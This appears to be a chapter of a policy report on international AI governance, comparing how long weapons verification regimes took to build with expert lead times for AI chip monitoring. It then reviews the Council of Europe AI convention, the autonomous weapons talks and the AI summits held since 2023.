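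That conclusion is stronger than the evidence can support. Hoffman counts more than 250,000 treaties, and 224 studies can cover only a small part of them. Governments also choose which treaties to give enforcement powers, and they may choose those they already intend to obey. Individual treaties can also do better than the average. The world has phased out nearly all production of CFCs, and few people doubt that the Montreal Protocol contributed. The protocol does fit Hoffman's pattern in one respect, because it restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined.

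The notification convention has no comparable penalty. Parties can take a dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but any state can exempt itself from both when it joins. An AI reporting agreement modelled on it would be quick to negotiate but would depend on governments being willing to report their own failures.

Hoffman also found that treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments regarded as normal. Studies of the longer-term legal effects of ratification found much smaller ones, and studies of entry into force found none. If this is right, much of a treaty's influence comes before it is legally binding, and the years between adoption and entry into force matter less than they seem to. The delay matters more for a treaty that depends on inspections, since inspectors usually have no right of access until the treaty binds the country they want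 to visit.

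## How long verification takes to build, for weapons and for AI

A right of access is useful only if there are inspectors to exercise it, with instruments and procedures that both sides accept. For weapons, governments have taken between seven months and several decades to put these in place, and one attempt failed after more than six years. Nobody has built such a system for AI, so the only figures are experts' estimates.

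### Four attempts to check on weapons

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 1957, partly to keep countries from using civilian nuclear aid to make weapons. Its first safeguards (inspections and accounting rules) dated from 1961 and covered only small research reactors. The agency extended them to larger reactors a few years later. In 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, the agency's board approved a model agreement for comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country. A committee had negotiated the model in about nine months, helped by a decade of practice with narrower rules.

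Countries then joined at different speeds. Finland's agreement took effect in February 1972. West Germany, Italy and several neighbours already had a regional inspectorate, Euratom, and their agreement took effect only in 1977.

Under comprehensive safeguards, inspectors mainly checked the material that a state had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. In 1993 the agency began a reform named Programme 93+2 because its staff meant to finish within two years, but it took four. Some measures, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, needed no new legal power and could start early. The others required a new agreement with each country, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The board approved the model text in May 1997, but most European Union members did not bring it into force until 2004, and the United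 States until 2009.

Seismologists had much longer to prepare for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could detect underground explosions by sharing seismic data. The group ran international trials in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995, although for most of this time governments were not negotiating a treaty that could use the results. When formal talks opened in 1994, negotiators could build on methods that scientists had already tried. Work on the permanent network, with 337 planned stations and laboratories, began after the treaty opened for signature in 1996. The network was half-built when it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and about nine tenths of the planned facilities were ready by 2025.

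Verification started fastest under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, and its inspectors started work in the Soviet Union on 1 July, a month after the treaty entered into force. Within two months they had visited more than a hundred sites. Their job was fairly simple, because missiles are large and the Soviet government had listed where they were. Equipment took longer to set up. The treaty also allowed the Americans to X-ray certain shipments leaving a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, but their scanner did not start working until early 1990.

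Governments had no such success with biological weapons. In January 1995 the members of the 1972 convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections it lacked. Government experts had already studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

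| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive nuclear safeguards | IAEA founded, 1957 | Model agreement, 1971 | 14 years |
| Additional Protocol | Iraqi programme found, 1991 | Model text, 1997 | 6 years |
| Test-ban monitoring | Expert group set up, 1976 | Treaty opened for signature, 1996 | 20 years, with the network still incomplete in 2025 |
| INF inspections | Treaty signed, December 1987 | First inspections, July 1988 | 7 months |
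| Biological weapons protocol | Talks began, January 1995 | Talks collapsed, July 2001 | 6½ years, without result |

AI verification would include tasks at both ends of this range. Counting chips in a listed data centre resembles counting missiles at a listed base. Finding out what the chips are computing is more like inspecting a vaccine plant, where the same equipment can do permitted or forbidden work.

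### Why inspections make bargaining harder

The American objection to the biological weapons protocol illustrates a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that monitoring that shows whether a country is complying can also show a rival where that country is weak. If the minimum monitoring needed to prove compliance reveals too much, the two sides cannot agree, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

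Suppose inspectors must see 60 percent of a country's military sites to be confident it is complying, but a rival who had seen 40 percent could plan a successful attack. No quota of inspections will satisfy both sides. If a new instrument gives inspectors the same confidence from 30 percent of the sites, any quota between 30 and 40 percent will work. So for some of the years that governments spend arguing over inspections, they are waiting for a better instrument, or for relations to improve enough that an attack seems unlikely.

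The most sensitive secrets in AI are a model's code and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that governments might one day guard this information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

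A rival gains less from knowing where the chips are and who owns them than from knowing what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments could therefore probably agree to declare their chips some time before they agree to let anyone check what the chips are doing.

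Technology might ease the second problem. One proposal is a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspected country sends in its code and data, the inspectors run their tests there, and only a short answer comes out, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Some AI chips also support confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to either party. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to test a model for safety without exposing it. But testing is much easier between willing partners than between rival states, and Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough for rivals to rely on.

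Governments could do without much of this technology if they gave inspectors more access. An inspector who may read all the code on a set of chips needs no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart find this hopeful, because governments with enough political will would not have to wait for engineers. But going by Coe and Vaynman's argument, governments are likely to resist letting a rival read their code more than other kinds of access, so the methods that are quickest to set up may take the longest to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site and have little contact with their home country for a time, since what they have seen may be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly.

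### What an AI inspector would have to establish

Take a rule that nobody may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The inspected country would declare its AI chips and what it had used them for. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four questions:

- Did the declared training and other work happen as described?
- Does that work comply with the rule?
- Have the declared data centres done any other large-scale work?
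- Are there any large groups of AI chips that nobody declared?

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the country has complied. All four matter, because a system that answers three with near certainty and one badly is only about as reliable as its weakest answer.

The same method could verify compliance with many rules, such as a government's promise to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, to share access to them or to stop developing them. In each case, the inspector has to identify the models, data and code before testing them. Being able to verify a rule doesn't mean the rule makes anyone safer, as SALT I's limit on launchers showed.

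Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. This keeps inspectors away from ordinary businesses and home computers, but their methods might not detect a small deployment of a powerful model.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say inspectors would have to monitor the chips they know about, track new ones as factories produce them, and find those that already exist. After comparing eight proposals for international agreements, they conclude that most of the attention has gone to monitoring known chips.

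Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few plants could follow each chip from production to its data centre. But by the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world already had about 20 million advanced AI chips, which countries would have to declare when they joined a treaty. The IAEA also starts with a state's initial report of its nuclear material.

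An agreement might also restrict research, since better training methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

### What could start within months

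Scher and Thiergart estimated how long dozens of mechanisms would take to develop, and rated how feasible each one was. These are some of the mechanisms they rated highly feasible and thought could be ready soonest:

| Mechanism | What it checks | Lead time given by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Where the chips are | Under 1 year |
| Site visits to count chips | Whether declared chips are present | Under 1 year |
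| Satellite images | Construction of data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Almost any declaration | Under 1 year |
| Cutting a data centre's power | That its chips are idle | Under 1 year |
| Jointly watched gates and fences | Chips entering or leaving a site | Under 2 years |
| Power signatures | That chips are doing approved work | Under 2 years |

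These estimates exclude the time needed for diplomacy. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers already badly want an agreement, with a worldwide determination like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their lead times therefore begin roughly where the bargaining described in earlier sections ends.

Three of the six "layers" that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could answer all four questions by itself, so the layers back one another up. These three need little new technology and have long-standing precedents. The IAEA, for example, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

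Verification methods that rely on people work better when many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues are still unsure how reliable these methods are, because that depends on how many people would know of a violation and how loyal they are. The number of people involved may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

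Identifying a chip's work by its power signature requires some cooperation at the start. An inspector watches the code while the chips do approved work, such as answering users' questions with a particular model, and records how much electricity the chips draw. Later the inspector measures only the electricity, and asks to see the code again if the pattern changes. Researchers have identified computing tasks from such measurements, but not when the operator was trying to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart expect that making enough monitoring equipment would take months to years.

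Scher and Thiergart are more enthusiastic about limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of about a hundred can answer questions by itself and needs to send out only text. If inspectors ensure that each group has only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside, its chips can keep serving users but are of little use for a large training run. In one of their examples, training through such connections would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for one of Meta's Llama models, even assuming a hundredfold improvement in efficiency.

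This would need site visits and cameras but no access to code. The main drawbacks are that it could prevent the chips from producing images or video, and that inspectors would have to revise the limit as training methods change. Scher and Thiergart give a lead time of under one year in their summary table but under two years in their detailed discussion, which suggests their estimates are rough.

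*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a more recent survey, is consistent with this picture. It sorts 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and lists physical inspection, power monitoring and trade data analysis among those governments could use now.

With these methods, governments could probably verify an agreement to declare and count chips, or to shut down some data centres temporarily. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it could interrupt services people depend on that run on the same chips. If an agreement banned some work but let most of it continue, inspectors would need to know much more about what the chips are doing.

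### What needs new hardware

The other three layers in Baker and colleagues' paper use devices inside or beside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe how ready each layer is, and the last column adds Scher and Thiergart's lead times for the closest matching mechanisms:

| Layer | What it checks | Readiness according to Baker and colleagues | Lead time given by Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
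| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed record of its work | Limited versions exist, but rivals could not yet rely on them | 2–5 years for new chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | 1–3 years for a secure processor added to existing chips |
| Analogue sensors, with partial re-running | Whether power use and repeated samples match the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and needs trusted computing centres | 1–5 years for partial re-running |

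The match is loose, particularly for network taps, because the secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could do more than read data.

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most detail. A chip could sign a record showing which code and data produced a model. But the inspecting government would have to trust a chip that its rival operates and may have designed. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put performance and early release ahead of security, and designers usually cannot correct a hardware flaw after manufacture. If today's chips prove inadequate, countries might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

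Adding a separate device to existing chips avoids some of this. One version encloses the AI chip and a small secure processor in a case that reveals or resists tampering. The processor can be fairly slow, so engineers can keep it simple and both governments can examine the design. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and about another year for mass production and installation. Elsewhere they give one to three years for the whole process.

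Network taps read some of the data that passes between chips. The strongest versions would require companies to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture this traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic, and other methods would be needed to find undeclared chips.

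Analogue sensors record physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors would combine them with partial re-running, in which a developer keeps detailed records of a training run and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of it to check that the results match. The inspectors would need a computing centre that both sides trust, possibly in a neutral country. Agreeing on trustworthy hardware for the centre would be harder than constructing the building, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it could take years of joint work.

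The inspectors could then use a method called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors have confirmed that 6.9 million of those hours went to permitted work, 300,000 remain, so a forbidden training run that needs 5 million could not have happened there that month. In practice the sums are less exact, because chips often repeat calculations and the sensors have margins of error. Baker and colleagues therefore think such methods suit rules under which a small amount of unexplained computing does not matter.

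Checking how developers use a finished model is harder than checking how they trained it, because inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres, which they estimate would take one to five years to arrange. They estimate two to six years for restricting what nearly all the world's AI chips can run. Confirming that a developer is using the same model that was tested would take one to four years, but would not show whether the test was any good. For designing models that refuse to help a government break a treaty, they give a range of 1 to 100 years, with a question mark.

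### Why money shortens the wait only partly

Some of these steps must be done in order. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with development and pilot projects, then having the best available experts try to break the devices, and only then manufacturing and installing them. Starting mass production before the tests are complete risks filling data centres with devices that nobody can trust or repair. Scher and Thiergart call the time such a sequence takes "serial time".

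A hypothetical project takes 30 months: 12 for design and six each for testing, production and installation. If extra money for engineers and technicians halved the time for design and installation but did not speed up testing or chip production, the project would take 21 months. Even if design and installation took no time, it would still take 12.

Diplomats can negotiate access while engineers test the devices, and governments can register existing chips and train inspectors before any new hardware is ready. But each government must make sure that the other has not interfered with the devices' design or manufacture, which adds steps that an ordinary commercial product doesn't need.

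The number of devices needed also affects how long verification takes to build. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre to get precise results, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per server rack would be much quicker to install but less precise. Devices built into new chips would reach data centres only as companies replaced their old chips, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take more than a year after production begins.

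Verification also becomes harder while the tools for it are being built. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that improvements in training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 chips when engineers began designing a verification device would require about 370 three years later. Inspectors who had prepared to watch a few very large data centres would then need to watch much smaller ones too. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see its role as giving governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before many others can build such systems.

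Early spending on this hardware was small. Baker and colleagues report that grants for research on secure devices attached to AI chips totalled $4.1 million in 2024, made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic programme. That would buy about 137 H100 chips at their price of $30,000 each. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, announced a further round, expected to be worth $2–10 million, that also covered other hardware mechanisms. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

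Work published in 2026 suggests that the hardest parts of verification were still far from use. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, and hardware off-switches as being in research and development, and noted that an international treaty would need these mechanisms most. The proposal for capturing traffic between chips and Scher's catalogue of ways to verify limits on research followed in June.

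A lead time counts from the start of serious work. A device that takes one to three years to build might have been ready between November 2025 and November 2027 if a government had made it a priority as soon as Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. Without such a programme, most of the one to three years still lies ahead.

### How reliable the lead times are

All the lead times for AI verification are expert estimates, not observed durations. Scher and Thiergart based theirs on published research and conversations with specialists, and call them rough. They assume inspectors will face a hostile state willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating the system, which is a reason for long development and testing. A less demanding agreement, or one between governments that trusted each other more, could start with simpler equipment. Scher and Thiergart think minimal versions of many mechanisms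 could be ready in months if a national government made them a priority, and more robust versions in a few years.

The history of weapons inspections gives some reason to expect delays. Programme 93+2 was meant to take two years and took four, although the IAEA already had inspectors, laboratories and more than thirty years of experience. If AI verification projects slipped by the same factor, an estimate of one to three years would become two to six. This is only one case, and the delay was partly legal and diplomatic. But an AI inspectorate would face those problems too, and it would have no existing organisation to build on.

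AI may also help engineers work faster. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems could help to find flaws in designs and carry out inspections without retaining what they observe. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to four years to develop AI systems that could examine secret material and report only a harmless result. Such help would shorten design and analysis more than production or installation, and both governments would first have to trust the AI system.

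Governments could start an agreement with site visits and declarations, and add devices later. Whether that works depends on how long the agreement can last without the devices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would need less and less time to reach the point where the pause began, and the other would have less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months.

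That figure depends on the numbers Gan chose and is not a forecast. In that example, a device that took one year to develop and install would be ready in time if work began on the first day of the pause, but one that took two or three years would be too late. Governments that want the option of a longer pause would therefore have to start building the devices before they have an agreement, as the seismologists did in 1976.

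## Two attempts at AI rules by treaty: the Council of Europe convention and autonomous weapons

Governments have made two long attempts to regulate AI by treaty, and neither has had to wait for verification technology. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, less than five years after it set up a committee to prepare for one. Talks on autonomous weapons began under an arms convention in 2013 and had not produced a treaty text by the end of 2026. Neither attempt was meant to limit how capable AI systems may become, so a treaty with that aim would probably be harder to conclude.

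### Waiting for the European Union

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union (EU), although all 27 EU countries are members of both. It can open its treaties to countries outside Europe, as it did with its convention on cybercrime. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the negotiations over the Council's AI convention.

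The Council's Committee of Ministers, where member states' foreign ministers meet, named AI a priority in July 2019. In September it set up a committee to study whether a legal framework was feasible. That committee recommended a binding convention in December 2020, held a public consultation the next spring and published possible elements of a treaty in December 2021. Its mandate then ended, and a second committee took over in January 2022. In June 2022 the ministers told the new committee to negotiate a binding agreement.

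Little happened for most of the following year, because the EU was still writing its own AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission, which negotiates on the EU's behalf, did not want a treaty that conflicted with that law. According to two of Hoxtell's interviews, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began in spring 2023, and the committee finished the text in March 2024.

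The ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the 46 members had negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and the Vatican. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

That was five years after the first committee was set up and 27 months after the order to negotiate. But the governments wrote most of the text in about a year, once the EU was ready. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the total time depended mainly on how long the parties took to start bargaining seriously.

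AI changed a great deal in those five years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month the Commission received its mandate and almost a year after the first committee had published the main elements of the treaty. The negotiators did not have to start again, because they were writing general principles that could apply to any AI system. A treaty that set technical limits would have been much more vulnerable to such changes.

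### What negotiators gave up for agreement

A country that ratifies the convention must apply its existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. If an AI system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get information about it and challenge its decisions. Governments must also assess the risks of AI systems and take steps to reduce them. The convention does not limit computing power or capabilities, and it creates no inspectorate.

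Negotiators had to choose between strict rules and wide participation, and they mostly chose participation. EU governments could accept weak rules in the treaty because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Hoxtell found that EU officials knew early on that complying with the AI Act would also satisfy the treaty.

The longest argument was about private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them by default and let governments opt out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to leave them out by default and let governments opt in. A government could have ended up with the same obligations under either model, but under the EU's, the United States would have had to openly exempt its companies from a human rights treaty.

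American negotiators also had little authority to offer more. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf.

The American approach prevailed, with a condition the Commission had asked for. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", a phrase that could cover almost anything. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three such declarations. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles through the AI Act. Because the AI Act was already law, the convention probably added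 little to what companies in the EU had to do.

Companies seem to have expected this. Hoxtell notes that their representatives attended far fewer of the committee's full meetings after July 2023, when a consolidated draft appeared. Campaign groups protested that most risks to human rights come from how private companies design and use AI, and that a treaty excluding them could become merely symbolic.

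The United States wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI. American officials argued that this would prevent governments that refused limits on those uses, such as China's, from joining and claiming to meet the standard. But EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. The convention exempts activities that protect national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law, and it leaves out national defence altogether.

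Governments also resisted binding rules on research because they feared the rules would hold back innovation. The final text mentions risks that arise during a system's design but leaves each country to decide what to do about them.

A treaty on dangerous AI capabilities would have to cover much of what these negotiators left out. Private companies develop most of the leading models, some of the worst risks could arise before a model is released, and governments want the technology partly for their own security. Such a treaty would therefore probably take more than the year of serious bargaining spent here, even among friendly governments.

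Only governments could join the group that drafted the text, and its documents were classified. Officials told Hoxtell that this made the talks quicker and more candid, because negotiating positions had been leaking. Campaigners and companies could comment on drafts but had little time to do so. They still won some changes, including a duty to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights.

### One ratification in two years

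The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. This is a much easier condition to meet than that of the test ban treaty, which 44 named states must ratify. Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU.

By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026, almost exactly two years after the ministers adopted the text. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have been in force in December 2026 even if four more states had ratified in the last week of October.

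The EU approved the convention fairly quickly once the process started. The Commission sent its ratification proposal to EU governments in June 2025, and the EU ratified eleven months later. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

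The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but the EU signed on their behalf and none of them is listed separately. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine.

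The United States signed the convention under President Biden. The Trump administration has since rescinded an executive order that took the same approach to private contractors as the convention, so American ratification looks unlikely, but the convention can enter into force without it.

This is not unusually slow for a treaty. The environmental treaties that Mazzega studied took a median of 4.4 years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the AI convention would enter into force in about October 2028. Governments may also see little urgency in ratifying a convention that mostly restates their existing commitments.

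### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Since the Council of Europe convention leaves out defence, governments have had to discuss military AI elsewhere. The longest-running talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Only some of these weapons use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a person still chooses the target.

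The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. It has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the parties could add one on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The talks therefore include the main military powers, unlike the Ottawa landmine talks, but the parties decide by consensus.

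In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place the following May. In December 2016 they agreed to set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

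By the convention's review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Others, including the United States and Russia, did not, and the conference only continued the discussions. Two years later the parties asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The group reached consensus on those elements in September 2026, almost thirteen years after the first mandate.

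The meeting schedule was part of the problem. From 2024 to 2026 the experts held two one-week sessions a year, or about six weeks of formal meetings in total. Long gaps between sessions slow agreement in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, but more sessions might not have changed the positions of governments that opposed binding rules.

### The mandate of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

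The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to elaborate an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The parties did not commit to a binding result or authorise negotiations on one.

Delegations disagreed over the verb in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations objected to "negotiate". To diplomats, "negotiate" suggests a text that governments expect to be bound by, while "elaborate" lets the experts write the same text without that expectation.

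Russia caused further delay by objecting to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. In earlier rounds, Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, while the United States had preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Both governments thus opposed a binding treaty, although they disagreed about most other military questions in 2026.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called in 2023 for governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. They missed that target, and would have done so even if the conference had accepted the seven countries' proposal, because only six weeks of the year remained and governments had not agreed on a treaty text. For the target to be realistic, the parties would have needed a negotiating mandate in 2023 or soon after.

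Support was broad where consensus was not required. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. The Red Cross counts 163 states behind that call, or 84 percent of the UN's 193 members. That is far more than the hundred or so in Geneva, which may be partly because voting for the resolution required less of a government than accepting binding rules.

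If the parties in Geneva had voted under the default two-thirds rule for adopting treaties, the supporters of binding rules would probably have won, since they would have needed 86 votes with all 128 parties present. But a vote would not have made the United States or Russia ratify the treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. She also regretted that the procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said the delay would put civilians at risk. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but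 could have been much worse".

Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts' previous mandate let them formulate only the elements of an instrument, and now they can write the instrument itself. But they could spend two years on a good draft and still face the same governments' opposition to making it binding. The Red Cross's reading is more useful for estimating when autonomous weapons will be under binding rules. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) also stresses that the diplomats did not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

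Binding rules would be years away even if the parties adopted a protocol when the two years end in November 2028. The convention's protocols on blinding lasers and on unexploded munitions each took a little under three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect in the second half of 2031, and only for the states that had accepted it. That would be almost eighteen years after the parties first agreed to discuss the subject.

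Autonomous weapons are already arriving. The Reuters report describes growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, although public information does not always show how much control a person had over a particular attack. An agreement would therefore have a negative margin, meaning that it would come after the weapons had begun to arrive. It could still be useful, as the landmine treaty was, even though armies had used mines for a long time before it. But armies would have to give up or change weapons they had bought and learned to rely on, as with multiple warheads in the 1970s.

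### Which was faster, and who was missing

| | Council of Europe convention | Autonomous weapons talks |
|---|---|---|
| First mandate to discuss the subject | September 2019 | November 2013 |
| Mandate to write an instrument | June 2022 | November 2026 |
| Text adopted | May 2024 | None by December 2026 |
| Ratifications | One by October 2026 | – |
| Main gaps | National security and defence; each party decides how to deal with companies | Whether any rules will be binding |
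| Important states outside or opposed | China and Russia have not signed | The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules |

The Council of Europe took 56 months to get from its first mandate to an adopted text, while the autonomous weapons talks had lasted 156 months without one. The Council was probably faster partly because its negotiators came from countries with similar political systems and mostly applied existing commitments to a new subject. They also had fewer governments to satisfy, but the arms control record suggests that the number matters less than how much the main parties disagree.

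The most difficult government was willing to sign the European convention but not a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States could join the convention because the negotiators let each country decide how to deal with its companies. In Geneva, supporters of binding rules have no similar concession to make, because the two sides disagree about whether to be bound. Supporters could exempt certain weapons or loosen the rules on human control, but those changes would weaken the treaty where campaigners most want it to be strict. The United States and China have shown, with their statement on human control of military AI, that rivals can accept less formal commitments.

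China's absence from the European convention matters more for frontier AI than the small number of ratifications. Even if all 21 signatories ratified, the convention would not apply to Chinese developers, and the United States could choose a light approach to its own developers. Hoxtell thinks the convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. Only five of those countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) had signed by October 2026.

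Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could also work outside the consensus rule, which some observers and former military officials quoted by The News International think states should be ready to consider. A group of willing governments could write its own treaty, as in Ottawa, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Either route would probably be quicker than waiting for Russia and the United States, but neither country would be likely to join.

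Such a treaty could still do some good. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. If many countries can make or buy simple versions, each country that agrees not to leaves these groups one fewer place to get them.

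## Summits, United Nations bodies and US-China talks on AI since 2023

Governments have done most of their AI diplomacy since 2023 without treaties. They held four summits and set up two United Nations bodies, and the United States and China twice opened talks. Almost everything they agreed was non-binding, so they did not have to wait for parliaments to ratify it or inspectors to verify it. The remaining delays came from setting dates, appointing people and persuading rivals to meet.

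### Four summits, each after a longer gap

The first AI summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together, but the declaration put no limits on anyone. The summit's most lasting product was a scientific report on AI risks by an international group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

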